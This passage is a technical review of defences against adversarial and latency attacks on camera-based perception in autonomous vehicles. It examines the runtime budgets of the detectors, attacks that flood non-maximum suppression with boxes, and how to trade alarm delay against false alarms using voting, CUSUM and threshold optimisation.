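The table shows the time between frames at three camera frame rates. The last column subtracts the 23 milliseconds that the perception system itself takes. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured that time in *Overload* for the small object detector YOLOv5s on Nvidia's Jetson NX, a compact computer for robots and vehicles.

| Frames per second | Time per frame | Distance at 50 km/h | Left for a blocking check |
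|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ms | 1.4 m | 77 ms |
| 30 | 33 ms | 0.46 m | 10 ms |
| 55 | 18 ms | 0.25 m | none |

A check that runs in parallel can use the whole interval, or several intervals if it skips frames.

*Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues) treats a total latency above 100 milliseconds as unsafe for driving. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single deadline suits every vehicle, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and the control software. I use 100 milliseconds below as a rough limit, though it is generous for a detector because the rest of the system needs part of that time.

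### VisionGuard (2021) on a server processor

Kantaros and colleagues timed VisionGuard (2021) on an Intel Xeon Gold 6148, a server processor. The brightening check took 18 milliseconds for a 32-by-32-pixel sign image, and the compression check took 80 milliseconds for a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image. The kernel density detector took less than a millisecond per image because it does not alter the image, but it did no better than chance on ImageNet.

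VisionGuard takes 80 milliseconds per image, so it can check 12.5 images a second, or about every fifth frame from a camera running at 55 frames per second. Kantaros and colleagues conclude that it can check every twelfth frame because they multiplied 0.08 seconds by 55 and mistakenly took the result, 4.4, as the number of frames checked per second. It is the number of frames that arrive during one check.

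Skipping frames adds to the detection delay. If an attack begins just after a checked frame, the next checked frame arrives 73 milliseconds later and the check takes another 80. Even if the detector flags the first attacked frame it checks, the alarm comes after about 153 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres.

The 18 milliseconds for a sign just fits the interval between frames at 55 frames per second. However, that time covers only one sign and excludes finding it and cutting it out of the camera frame. Checking three signs one after another would take 54 milliseconds. A graphics processor might be considerably faster than the Xeon, and a small onboard processor might be slower, so these figures are only a rough guide to performance in a car.

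### Which patch defences fit into 100 milliseconds?

Zheng and colleagues also timed the patch defences in their benchmark. SAC was the fastest, and Ad-YOLO and NutNet also took less than 100 milliseconds per image. Zmask, NAPGuard and LGS took several hundred milliseconds, and DIFFender and Jedi took more than a second. PAD took about 30 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres.

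Of the three defences that nearly tied for the best average precision under attack, only NutNet runs within the time limit. NAPGuard would add several metres to the car's reaction distance if the car had to wait for its result before acting.

Two of the consistency checks, PhySense and RACF, are also fast enough to keep pace with the camera according to their reported times, but both ran on a server. The same code can be much slower on an onboard computer, as the tests of PatchBlock show.

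### PatchBlock and the label "real-time"

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, designed a patch defence specifically for small onboard computers. It cuts the image into chunks with a sliding window 50 pixels wide and compares each chunk with its neighbours using mutual information, which measures how much one set of pixel values reveals about another:

$$I(P; N) = \sum_{p,n} \Pr(p,n) \log_2 \frac{\Pr(p,n)}{\Pr(p)\Pr(n)}$$

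Here $p$ and $n$ are pixel values in the chunk and its neighbours. If both areas use two brightness levels equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit when the levels always match and 0 when they are unrelated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high mutual information where a chunk overlaps a patch.

An isolation forest then picks out the unusual chunks. It repeatedly splits the chunks into smaller groups, and an unusual chunk tends to end up alone after a few splits. The standard version splits at random, while PatchBlock chooses splits that separate the values well, which takes fewer steps. PatchBlock then breaks each suspicious chunk down into simple patterns and discards the weakest, keeping 85% to 90% of the information. The published algorithm does this to the chunks ranked most unusual in every image, so it works as a cleaning filter. To make it raise an alarm, a designer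 would have to add a rule for how unusual a chunk must be to trigger one.

Comparing chunks only with their neighbours, instead of with the whole image, cut the time for that step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop. The table shows the full runtime per image on three computers.

| Computer | Classification | Person detection | Distance at 50 km/h during person detection |
|---|---|---|---|
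| Laptop | 0.07 s | 0.326 s | 4.5 m |
| Jetson Orin | 0.20 s | 0.782 s | 11 m |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 0.32 s | 1.384 s | 19 m |

The person-detection runtimes seem too slow for a car, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe them as feasible for real-time applications. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 41 new frames while the Orin Nano processes one, and the car travels 19 metres before the object detector starts on the cleaned image. Their description is more reasonable for a fixed surveillance camera or a robot moving at walking pace, which would cover about 2 metres in the same time.

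PatchBlock runs on the computer's main processor while the perception network runs on the graphics processor. Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep both busy by cleaning two to four images at a time. This can raise throughput, but it doesn't produce any result sooner, because the network still has to wait for each cleaned image. At 30 frames per second, collecting four images delays the first by 100 milliseconds.

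PatchBlock is light compared with similar defences. In one comparison it took 0.32 seconds per image, against 0.43 for ODDR, an earlier method, and 1.13 for Jedi. It also used about a third as much energy as Jedi, which could matter for a battery-powered drone.

PatchBlock also restored much of the lost accuracy. On the Jetson Orin, a patch cut the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 from 80% to 3%, and PatchBlock brought it back to 68%. PatchBlock also raised the person-detection score on the INRIA photographs from 14.28% to 92.86%. Those two scores match 2/14 and 13/14, which suggests that the person-detection test was very small.

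### Ways to save time

Running a check in parallel with the perception network helps most when the system needs only an alarm, not a repaired image. With an alarm rule added, PatchBlock on a Jetson Orin could warn about 0.8 seconds after a patch appeared, without delaying any frames. The printed patch that Cao and colleagues tested hid a pedestrian for 2.3 seconds, so the warning could come about a third of the way through that period. The car in that test was moving at only 7 km/h, and at higher speeds the same delay would use up much more of the distance available for stopping. A parallel check also saves no time if it competes with the perception network for the same processor.

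A designer can also restrict checks to objects that affect safety. A car approaching a junction needs to verify the stop sign ahead but can ignore a parked car on the far side of the road. A transformation check then runs small cut-outs through the classifier instead of whole frames. This works for signs with the wrong label and for phantom objects, but not for pedestrians hidden by an attack.

Another option is to run a slow defence only when needed. *ARES* (2025) describes a scheduler that normally runs a fast object detector with little protection, and switches to a slow, certifiably robust one when it detects an attack. The idea comes from mixed-criticality systems, in which a computer drops or delays less important work when a vital task needs more time. Switching between detectors raised the frame rate by up to 8.9 times over the baseline. In randomly generated workloads, the scheduler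 could also guarantee deadlines 41% to 63% more often.

This saving depends on a first alarm that is reliable and uses little compute. If the first alarm misses an attack, the robust object detector never runs on it, while frequent false alarms keep the machine in its slow mode. An attacker could also set off the alarm to slow the machine down. Gu and colleagues describe a similar risk in systems that fall back to a safe mode whenever they cannot verify an input.

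### Attacks that slow down perception

Some attacks aim directly at the time budget. An object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then uses non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates. NMS compares boxes in pairs, so its workload grows roughly with the square of their number. With 100 boxes there are 4,950 possible pairs, while 20,000 boxes give about 200 million. Chen and colleagues approximate the runtime as

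$$T \approx \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } n \leq N \\ \alpha n^2 & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of boxes entering NMS, $T_{\text{base}}$ is a fixed overhead, and $N$ and $\alpha$ depend largely on the hardware.

Overload, a digital attack, changes pixels to raise the object detector's confidence in as many boxes as possible, concentrating on parts of the image that do not yet contain many objects. Most attacked images produced more than 20,000 boxes, close to the model's maximum of 25,200, while clean images typically produced a few dozen.

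Under attack, the time per image on the Jetson NX rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds, and the frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second. Attacking only a quarter of the images reduced the frame rate to 12.3. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, slowed from 16 to 54 milliseconds per image.

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole model and can change any pixel. Preparing a batch of 16 images took about three minutes on a server graphics card, so this version could not respond to a live camera. They acknowledge that the setting may be impractical and leave a printed version to future work.

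Muller and colleagues built DetStorm, a physical attack that uses a projector. It divides the view from the attacker's own camera into zones such as road, cars and buildings. For each zone it looks up a pattern prepared in advance, then joins the patterns into one image and projects it onto the scene. The attacker's laptop updated the image about 29 times a second.

They carried out 34 attacks outdoors and measured the delay by replaying the test car's recordings while the car stood still. The table gives the total perception time on three of the five computers they tested.

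| Computer | Normal | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti, in the test car | 0.06 s | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

The RTX 2080 Ti result is more worrying than the Jetson Nano's 8.1 seconds, because the RTX 2080 Ti normally meets the 100-millisecond limit with time to spare, while the Jetson Nano was too slow even without an attack. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 25 metres during a 1.79-second delay. Muller and colleagues caused collisions only in a simulator, where delays of 0.27 seconds or more were enough.

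The delay did not transfer between object detectors, not even between two sizes of YOLOv5, so the attacker has to know the exact model to cause it. However, in 63% of cases, a projected pattern made for one model still suppressed real objects when used against another.

Attacks that slow perception by flooding non-maximum suppression (NMS) with boxes also delay other defences. A consistency check like PercepGuard needs the tracked boxes as input, so it cannot raise an alarm until they arrive. A counter that tallies boxes before NMS could raise an alarm much sooner, since thousands of boxes in one frame are hard to mistake for ordinary traffic.

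### Restoring the frame rate by retraining

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, trained object detectors to resist phantom objects. They noticed that attacks create phantoms more easily in the background than on real objects, so they concentrated the training there. They also calculated how many boxes a given computer can process in time. At 30 frames per second, non-maximum suppression (NMS) must finish within 33.3 milliseconds minus the network's own running time. Training continued until the average number of boxes under attack stayed below the box limit.

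On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, and it requires no extra check at runtime. However, it lowers accuracy on clean images. The score for YOLOv5s fell from 73% to 69% on the everyday photographs in the VOC collection and from 51% to 35% on the BDD driving images.

The speed measurements also come from VOC, so the headline figure does not show how the method would affect performance on the road. In ordinary driving, the retrained model would score almost a third lower than the original, even if the car never encountered an attack. Under attack, the retrained model scored 25% to 29% on BDD, compared with 5% to 8% for the original, which is a large improvement but still poor.

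### Do these attacks work in realistic deployments?

*Latency NMS Attacks*, a NeurIPS 2025 study by Monteuuis and colleagues, concludes that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". It tested four digital attacks, including Overload, on a range of models and hardware. The attacks did not cause the delays claimed for them or transfer to other models, and the rest of the system could tolerate the delays they did cause.

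Gu and colleagues accept part of this evidence. The failure to transfer is well supported, since the tests covered 15 YOLO models. The hardware result is less direct because Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes on each computer, then worked out whether an attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. An attack could not exceed the limit on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could make NMS take 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 stayed below 0.5 seconds because it passes at most 8,000 boxes to NMS instead of 25,000.

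This seems to contradict the 230 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on a Jetson's graphics processor. The difference may come from the settings. Gu and colleagues say that the image resolution, confidence threshold, limit on boxes and NMS software are decisive, and they criticise the original attack studies for not stating them.

One defence in the sceptical study lowers the maximum number of final detections from 300 to 10, which left 6 to 8 boxes under attack. This limit applies after NMS, so it does not show that NMS ran any faster. It would also discard real pedestrians and cars on a busy street. Limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS would cap the amount of computation NMS has to do.

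The study did not test DetStorm. Gu and colleagues give the lack of public code as the reason, although Muller and colleagues' paper links to a code repository. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of an attack they did test, but did not measure this. There is therefore good evidence that existing digital attacks on NMS pose little danger to a modern object detector on a graphics processor, but much less evidence about projected attacks on older or slower systems.

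Limiting the work of NMS does not fully protect the tracker, because false objects can accumulate there from frame to frame. Gu and colleagues describe tests on a Jetson AGX Orin in which an attack called SlowTrack increased the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3 to 140 milliseconds. TrackShield, a defence that limits how many objects enter each matching step and removes likely false ones, cut tracking time to 6 milliseconds and reduced the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%.

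TrackShield adds about 1 millisecond per frame, which fits within even the 10 milliseconds left for a blocking check at 30 frames per second. It keeps tracking on schedule but does not restore the tracker's accuracy under attack, so the car would still need an alarm for when the list of objects is unreliable.

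## How should late warnings be traded against false alarms?

On AdvNet with LISA-CNN, the brightening check in VisionGuard (2021) has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 19%. At 30 frames per second, that is 5.7 false flags a second while an ordinary sign is in view. No car could react that often, so the system needs a further step that decides when flags on individual frames should raise an alarm that the rest of the car acts on.

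A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, which makes the detector miss more attacks, or by waiting for several flags, which delays the warning. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels another 46 centimetres during each extra frame.

### Rare attacks make almost every flag false

Suppose attackers have tampered with one road sign in a million, and a car checks one frame of each of a million signs. On average it raises 0.8 correct flags and 190,000 false ones. If $a$ is the share of signs that are attacked, the chance that a flagged sign is really attacked is

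$$P(\text{attacked} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.80\,a}{0.80\,a + 0.19\,(1-a)}$$

If the attack rate $a$ is one in a million, about one in 240,000 of the detector's flags would be right. In AdvNet, where about 60% of the images are attacked, 86% of the same detector's flags would be right.

Each flag multiplies the prior odds of an attack by 0.80/0.19, or about 4.2. Ten flags in a row multiply them by about 1.75 million, which raises odds of one in a million to better than even. This supports waiting for more flags before raising an alarm, provided that each frame is independent evidence.

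*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) provides measured figures, though its monitor predicts collisions rather than detecting attacks. The monitor reads the messages passed between the perception, prediction, planning and control software of Baidu's Apollo driving system, running in the CARLA simulator. A frame counts as unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation runs, aiming for a 5% false positive rate.

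At a simulated junction, where 15% of the test frames were unsafe, 71% of the frames the monitor flagged were unsafe. In a motorway scenario with 3.8% unsafe frames, only 22% of the flagged frames were unsafe. The share fell partly because unsafe frames were rarer on the motorway, but the monitor also recognised fewer of them (49% against 65%). The published figures also imply that its false positive rate there was about 7%, rather than the intended 5%.

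Even 3.8% is far higher than a real motorway would produce, because a third of the simulated motorway runs ended in a crash. If one frame in 10,000 came before a collision, the same monitor's flags would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

### Voting over a window

Kaur and colleagues built VisionGuard\* to use several frames of the same sign. It runs VisionGuard (2021) on every frame and takes a vote over a window of the current frame and the $T$ frames before it. If $d_n$ is 1 for a flagged frame and 0 otherwise, it computes

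$$s_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=t-T}^{t} d_n$$

and raises an alarm if $s_t$ is at least 0.5. The sum has $T+1$ terms, so the rule as printed leans slightly towards alarms: with $T = 10$, five flags in eleven frames are enough. The method needs a tracker that knows which frames show the same sign, and Kaur and colleagues assume a perfect one.

The table gives the share of frames that VisionGuard\* judged correctly in their phone videos. $T = 0$ is the single-frame detector.

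| Network and sign | T = 0 | T = 3 | T = 10 | T = 30 | Whole video so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, clean stop | 87.4% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked stop | 97.3% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LISA-CNN, clean speed limit | 85.4% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked speed limit | 95.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| LISA-CNN, clean yield | 92.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
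| LISA-CNN, attacked yield | 86.3% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| GTSRB-CNN, clean stop | 85.8% | 89.8% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN, attacked stop | 77.2% | 81.0% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 97.2% |

Every row is better at 30 frames than at zero, but several gains are small. Clean stop signs on LISA-CNN still trigger the alarm in almost 10% of frames after a second of voting.

Counting the votes takes about 10 microseconds, so nearly all of the added delay comes from waiting for frames. A sticker is on the sign from the first frame, so the vote can start at once. An attack that begins while the sign is already in view, such as a digital attack or the torch-activated pattern that Jiang and colleagues built, is harder to catch quickly. If the detector flags 80% of attacked frames and 19% of clean ones, a 30-frame window typically needs about 15 attacked frames, or half a second, before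 the vote changes. After three seconds of clean frames, a vote over the whole video needs about 93 attacked frames to change, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres.

### When a longer window makes things worse

For attacked yield signs, accuracy rose to 90.2% at 30 frames and fell to 83.3% over the whole video. The second figure is five sixths, and the other averages for attacked signs are also consistent with a set of six videos, so VisionGuard\* probably labeled one video clean from start to finish and classified the other five correctly.

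Voting over many frames helps only if the detector is right on most of them. A long vote is almost always right if the detector is right on 60% of frames, and almost always wrong if it is right on 40%. When Kaur and colleagues applied the same voting rule to the two rival detectors, longer votes made the entropy filter less accurate on attacked speed-limit signs with LISA-CNN. Its accuracy fell from 34% on single frames to 27% with a 30-frame window and 11% over the whole video.

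Majority voting barely helped the Mahalanobis detector on attacked stop signs with GTSRB-CNN, improving its accuracy only from 48.5% to 50%. The detector's strict threshold gives it a true positive rate of only 50% and a false positive rate of 8%, so a majority is too high a requirement. If frames were independent, raising an alarm when at least three of ten are flagged would catch about 94% of attacks and give false alarms on 4% of clean windows. The required share of flagged frames should lie between the false and true positive rates, and 50% is a good choice only when the two rates are about equally far from it.

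### How many votes are enough?

Kaur and colleagues also derive a condition under which voting is certain to beat a single frame. Let $p$ be the chance that the detector judges one frame correctly, and let $Y$ be the number of correct judgements among $L$ independent frames. The vote goes wrong if $Y$ is below $L/2$. The average of $Y$ is $pL$, so a wrong vote means that $Y$ has fallen short of its average by more than $L(2p-1)/2$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays that far:

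$$P(\text{vote wrong}) \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{L(2p-1)^2}{2}\right)$$

A single frame is wrong with probability $1-p$. The vote is therefore better whenever the right-hand side is smaller than $1-p$, and taking logarithms gives

$$L > \frac{2\,[\ln 2 - \ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

for any $p$ above 0.5. At $p = 0.6$, the top of the fraction is 3.22 and the bottom is 0.04, so $L$ must exceed 80.5 frames. At $p = 0.9$, it must exceed 9.4. Kaur and colleagues give 40.24 and 4.69 for these two cases, about half the correct values, because their examples drop the factor 2 at the front of their own formula.

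The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With three independent frames and $p = 0.9$, the vote is right if all three judgements are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Three votes already improve on 0.90, although the formula requires ten. At $p = 0.6$, three votes give 0.648, a small gain. The formula overestimates partly because it uses a two-sided inequality when only errors in one direction matter. Removing the unneeded side lowers the limits to 46 frames at $p = 0.6$ and 7.2 at $p = 0.9$. A designer who used this formula to set the window length would wait much longer than necessary if the frames were independent, and would have no guarantee if they weren't.

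### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A fixed window treats a frame from a second ago like the current one and then forgets it completely. Sequential change detection starts from a more suitable picture, in which measurements are normal up to some unknown moment and attacked afterwards. The aim is to notice the change soon after it happens. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence:

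$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + x_k)$$

The score $x_k$ is positive if frame $k$ looks attacked and negative if it looks clean. The alarm sounds when the running total $S_k$ reaches a threshold $h$. Because the total never drops below zero, a long clean stretch can't lower it so far that it delays the alarm for a later attack.

The natural choice for $x_k$ is the natural logarithm of the observation's probability under attack divided by its probability without one. With true and false positive rates of 80% and 19%, a flagged frame adds $\ln(0.80/0.19) = 1.44$ nats (the unit of evidence for natural logarithms), and an unflagged frame adds $\ln(0.20/0.81) = -1.40$. Starting from zero, the sequence flag, no flag, flag, flag gives totals of 1.44, 0.04, 1.48 and 2.91.

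On an attacked sign, the average frame adds

$$0.80 \times 1.44 - 0.20 \times 1.40 \approx 0.87 \text{ nats}$$

while on a clean sign it takes away 0.86. For independent frames, the average gap between false alarms is at least $e^h$ frames. A thousand hours at 30 frames per second contain 108 million frames, and the logarithm of 108 million is 18.5. With that threshold, the total needs about 18.5/0.87, or 21, attacked frames to reach the alarm.

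| Average gap between false alarms | Threshold | Detection delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.5 | 9 frames, 0.3 s | 4 m |
| 1 hour | 11.6 | 13 frames, 0.4 s | 6 m |
| 1,000 hours | 18.5 | 21 frames, 0.7 s | 10 m |
| 1 million hours | 25.4 | 29 frames, 1.0 s | 14 m |

The hours count only time with a sign in view, and the delay excludes the 18 milliseconds of runtime. Each tenfold cut in false alarms delays the warning by fewer than three extra frames. On these figures, a rather poor single-frame detector becomes a quite usable alarm, but the warning comes about 10 metres later.

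### Why ten metres is optimistic

The calculation treats the two rates as known, but for GTSRB-CNN they shifted from 95% and 4% on AdvNet to 77% and 14% on the new videos. A CUSUM alarm designed for the first pair would have an expected delay of 0.2 seconds and at least a thousand hours between false alarms. At the second pair, the same alarm would raise a false alarm about once an hour, even if frames were independent.

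Dependence between frames is a bigger problem. Successive frames show nearly the same sign in nearly the same light, so a detector that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. VisionGuard (2021) wrongly flagged 12.6% of single frames of clean stop signs with LISA-CNN. If those errors were independent, voting over ten frames would have been wrong in less than 1% of cases, but it was wrong in 11.4%.

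The collision monitor gives similar evidence. Cheng and colleagues compared an alarm at the first flagged frame with one that waits for three flagged frames in a row, which takes only 0.1 seconds longer at 20 frames per second. Their precision and recall figures for the motorway test imply that the first version raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 runs without a crash, and the second in 39. If frame errors had been independent at the measured rate, three in a row would have appeared in only about one in eight of those runs. With a stricter frame threshold, aimed at a false positive rate of 1%, waiting reduced false alarms more, from 30 runs to 19, but it also reduced the number of crashes detected from 21 of 25 to 16.

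Suppose, as a crude model, that each VisionGuard (2021) verdict repeats for ten frames before the next independent one. Two false verdicts close together then push the CUSUM total past its threshold of 18.5, and an alarm designed to go off falsely once in a thousand hours does so about every 11 seconds. To restore the thousand-hour interval, the designer has to count each group of ten frames as one observation, which increases the detection delay to about 186 frames, or 6.2 seconds. The car travels 86 metres in that time. In the earlier drive-by test of a stickered stop sign, filming started about 75 metres away, so the car would have passed the sign before the alarm.

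Some errors last for the whole approach. If a faded or graffiti-covered sign looks attacked from every distance, no choice of window or threshold on the running total will help. The false alarm rate then depends on the number of such signs along the road, not on the frame rate.

A designer can measure the false-alarm rate only by running the complete alarm on ordinary drives and counting the false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are rarer than one per thousand hours, a designer needs about 3,000 hours with clean signs in view and no alarm. The clean videos used to test VisionGuard\* total about three minutes.

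### Setting the threshold by expected damage

A target such as one false alarm per thousand hours is arbitrary. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, instead choose the threshold $\eta$ that minimises the defender's total loss over a period of $T$ time steps:

$$\text{loss} = C \cdot FP(\eta) \cdot T + \sum_{k=k_a}^{k_a+\delta(\eta)} D(k)$$

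The first term is the cost of false alarms, where $C$ is the cost of one and $FP$ is the false positive rate. The second is the damage $D(k)$ that an attack does from its start at step $k_a$ until the alarm $\delta$ steps later. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the threshold and starts the attack when it will do the most damage. Their algorithm tries every delay, finds the most damaging start time for each and keeps the delay with the smallest loss.

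Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, of which 100 are critical, such as the approach to a junction. An undetected attack causes a loss of 10 units per critical step and 1 unit per ordinary step, counting the step on which it starts, and each false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit. A sensitive setting has a delay of 2 steps and a false positive rate of 1%, while a cautious one has a delay of 10 steps and a rate of 0.01%. If the setting stays fixed throughout the run, the sensitive one loses 40 units, 10 from false alarms and 30 from the worst attack. The cautious one loses about 110 units, nearly all from an attack during the critical steps.

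A threshold that changes over time does better than either. Making the detector sensitive on the critical stretch and less sensitive elsewhere keeps false-alarm losses to about 1 unit and still limits the damage from the worst attack to 30 units. Ghafouri and colleagues also add a penalty for each change of threshold, because reconfiguring a detector takes effort. Here, the two changes reduce the total loss if the penalty for each is less than about 4.5 units. In their own case study, a simulated water network where damage varied with demand, changing the threshold also did better than the best fixed threshold.

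For a car, the detector's sensitivity schedule could depend on speed and a map. It shouldn't depend on the camera alone, because an attack that hides a stop sign would also hide the reason to raise the sensitivity.

The formula charges for one attack in full, however unlikely it is. That may suit a water company that expects to be a target, but a car manufacturer would probably want to multiply the damage by the chance of an attack. With CUSUM and independent frames, this changes less than one might expect. If damage builds up at a constant rate $D$ per frame, an attack occurs during the period with probability $q$, and each attacked frame adds $g$ nats, the best threshold is

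$$h = \ln\frac{g\,C\,T}{q\,D}$$

Making attacks a million times rarer raises $h$ by 13.8 and the delay by 16 frames, about half a second. If damage per frame is ten times higher near a junction, the best alarm there comes about three frames sooner, with ten times as many false alarms. This calculation leaves out the harm from a false alarm, which depends on whether the car brakes, slows down or only records the event.

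### Short and long windows together

A long window can pick up a faint change but reacts slowly, so a single window length suits only some attacks. In *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020) suggest running two copies of the same detector side by side, one with a short window for strong attacks and one with a long window for subtle ones. They make the suggestion in a remark and don't test it.

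Two alarms also produce two sets of false alarms. To keep the total the same, each alarm must raise false alarms about half as often, which adds less than one frame of delay in the CUSUM example. That seems worthwhile, though the added delay would be longer with correlated frames.

Memory also limits what an attacker can do without setting off any alarm. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths studied this in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), using a simulated chemical reactor with three attacked sensors. The detector squares the gap between each measurement and a model's prediction, and scales the result so that it averages 3 without an attack. They tuned the detector to a 5% false positive rate at every window length.

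An attacker who stays just below the threshold can hold the squared gap at 7.8 against a detector that checks one reading at a time. A window of 4 readings lowers this to 5.3 per reading, and a window of 50 lowers it to 3.6. As the window grows, the value approaches 3, the same limit as under CUSUM. The attacker can still do harm but has to keep the falsified readings closer to normal.

These numbers don't carry over directly to cameras. Tunga and colleagues define the false alarm rate as one divided by the average number of readings before a false alarm, so a 5% rate means a false alarm every 20 readings on average. On a camera running at 30 frames per second, that is one every two thirds of a second. A tolerable rate would need a much higher detection threshold, which would let a stealthy attacker alter the readings more without triggering an alarm.

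### A guarantee for both errors

In *OT-DETECT*, Das and Ganguly (2026) try to prove limits on both false alarms and delay for the same detector. They start from samples of normal and attacked prediction errors and assume that the true distributions lie within a set distance of them. They find the pair of distributions within that distance that is hardest to tell apart, use it to score each new measurement, and add up the scores with CUSUM.

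Their first theorem limits the chance of any false alarm within $T$ steps to

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{h^2}{8V_T}\right)$$

where $V_T$ adds up a measure of how widely each step's score can vary. The second limits the chance that the alarm takes $d$ steps or more to $\exp(\theta h - d\,c_\theta)$, where $\theta$ and $c_\theta$ describe how strongly the attack pushes the score up. If $\eta_{FA}$ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm and $\eta_D$ the tolerated chance of a late one, both guarantees hold when

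$$\sqrt{8V_T \ln\frac{2}{\eta_{FA}}} \;\leq\; h \;\leq\; \frac{d\,c_\theta - \ln(1/\eta_D)}{\theta}$$

A weak attack has a small $c_\theta$, so the range may be empty unless the designer allows a longer delay. The designer can use the range to check whether the delay and false-alarm requirements are achievable together under the theorem.

For a camera, however, the guarantee is too loose to use. With the earlier scores of 1.44 and −1.40, a 10-second approach and a 1% tolerance for a false alarm, the left-hand side comes to about 160. At 0.87 nats per frame, the total takes around six seconds to reach that. The simple rule for independent frames needed only 18.5 for a thousand hours. The difference arises because the theorem does not account for how quickly clean frames pull the total back down, so the required threshold grows with the square root of the time covered instead of its logarithm.

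The theorem does not require independent measurements, but it does require that, without an attack, the next score is zero or negative on average given everything seen so far. Repeated false flags on a badly lit sign still break this condition, because after several of them the next frame will probably produce another.

Das and Ganguly tested the method on a simulated process with four water tanks. The table shows two attacks that replace the sensor readings with signals of different noise levels. The false alarm rate is the share of 150 runs in which the alarm sounded before the attack began at step 250.

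| Threshold | Weak attack: delay | Weak attack: false alarms | Strong attack: delay | Strong attack: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 steps | 6% | 2 steps | 10% |
| 50 | 279 steps | 0% | 8 steps | 0% |
| 80 | 521 steps | 0% | 11 steps | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 50 delays detection by six steps against the strong attack and by more than 200 against the weak one. Das and Ganguly call the method adversary-agnostic, but they trained it on 100 samples of attacked data, so it depends on having seen similar attacks. They chose their practical threshold by simulation, not from the theorem.

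### What alarms cost in monitors of ordinary failures

Few studies measure the downsides of attack alarms over long drives. Monitors for ordinary failures face the same trade-off, and some recent studies report it. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that warns when a LiDAR object detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. The monitor summarises the detector's internal activity and passes the summaries of the last few frames to a small network.

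About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. The table shows the best version's false-alarm rate at each detection rate. The last column is calculated from the other two and the 15%.

| Misses caught | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the last setting, a frame that triggers an alarm has only an 18% chance of containing a miss, compared with 15% for frames in general. Every version had to flag more than 90% of good frames to catch 99% of the misses.

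A longer window helped only a little, even though the frames were half a second apart and so should be less alike than neighbouring frames at 30 per second. With the full set of internal signals, the AUC rose from 67.9% for a single frame to 69.4% for two, then stayed almost flat up to eight frames, which cover 3.5 seconds. The false positive rate at 95% detection fell from 83% to 77%. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor should support other evidence rather than raise alarms by itself, which seems right.

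An early warning may also be a false alarm that happened to come before a crash. The collision monitor warned a median of 4.2 seconds before the motorway crashes and 2.8 seconds before the junction crashes. But frames counted as unsafe only within three seconds of a crash, so at least half of the motorway warnings began on frames labelled safe. The same monitor raised an alarm in 42 of 50 harmless runs, so some of those early warnings were probably false alarms. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about a rival monitor, which "detected" three crashes although every frame it flagged was safe.

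A monitor can also correctly detect what it checks for and still interrupt a safe drive. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined a driving model from Nvidia that writes down its intended manoeuvre before it plans a path. Their monitor raises an alarm if the path doesn't match the text, for example if the text describes a lane change and the path turns into the kerb.

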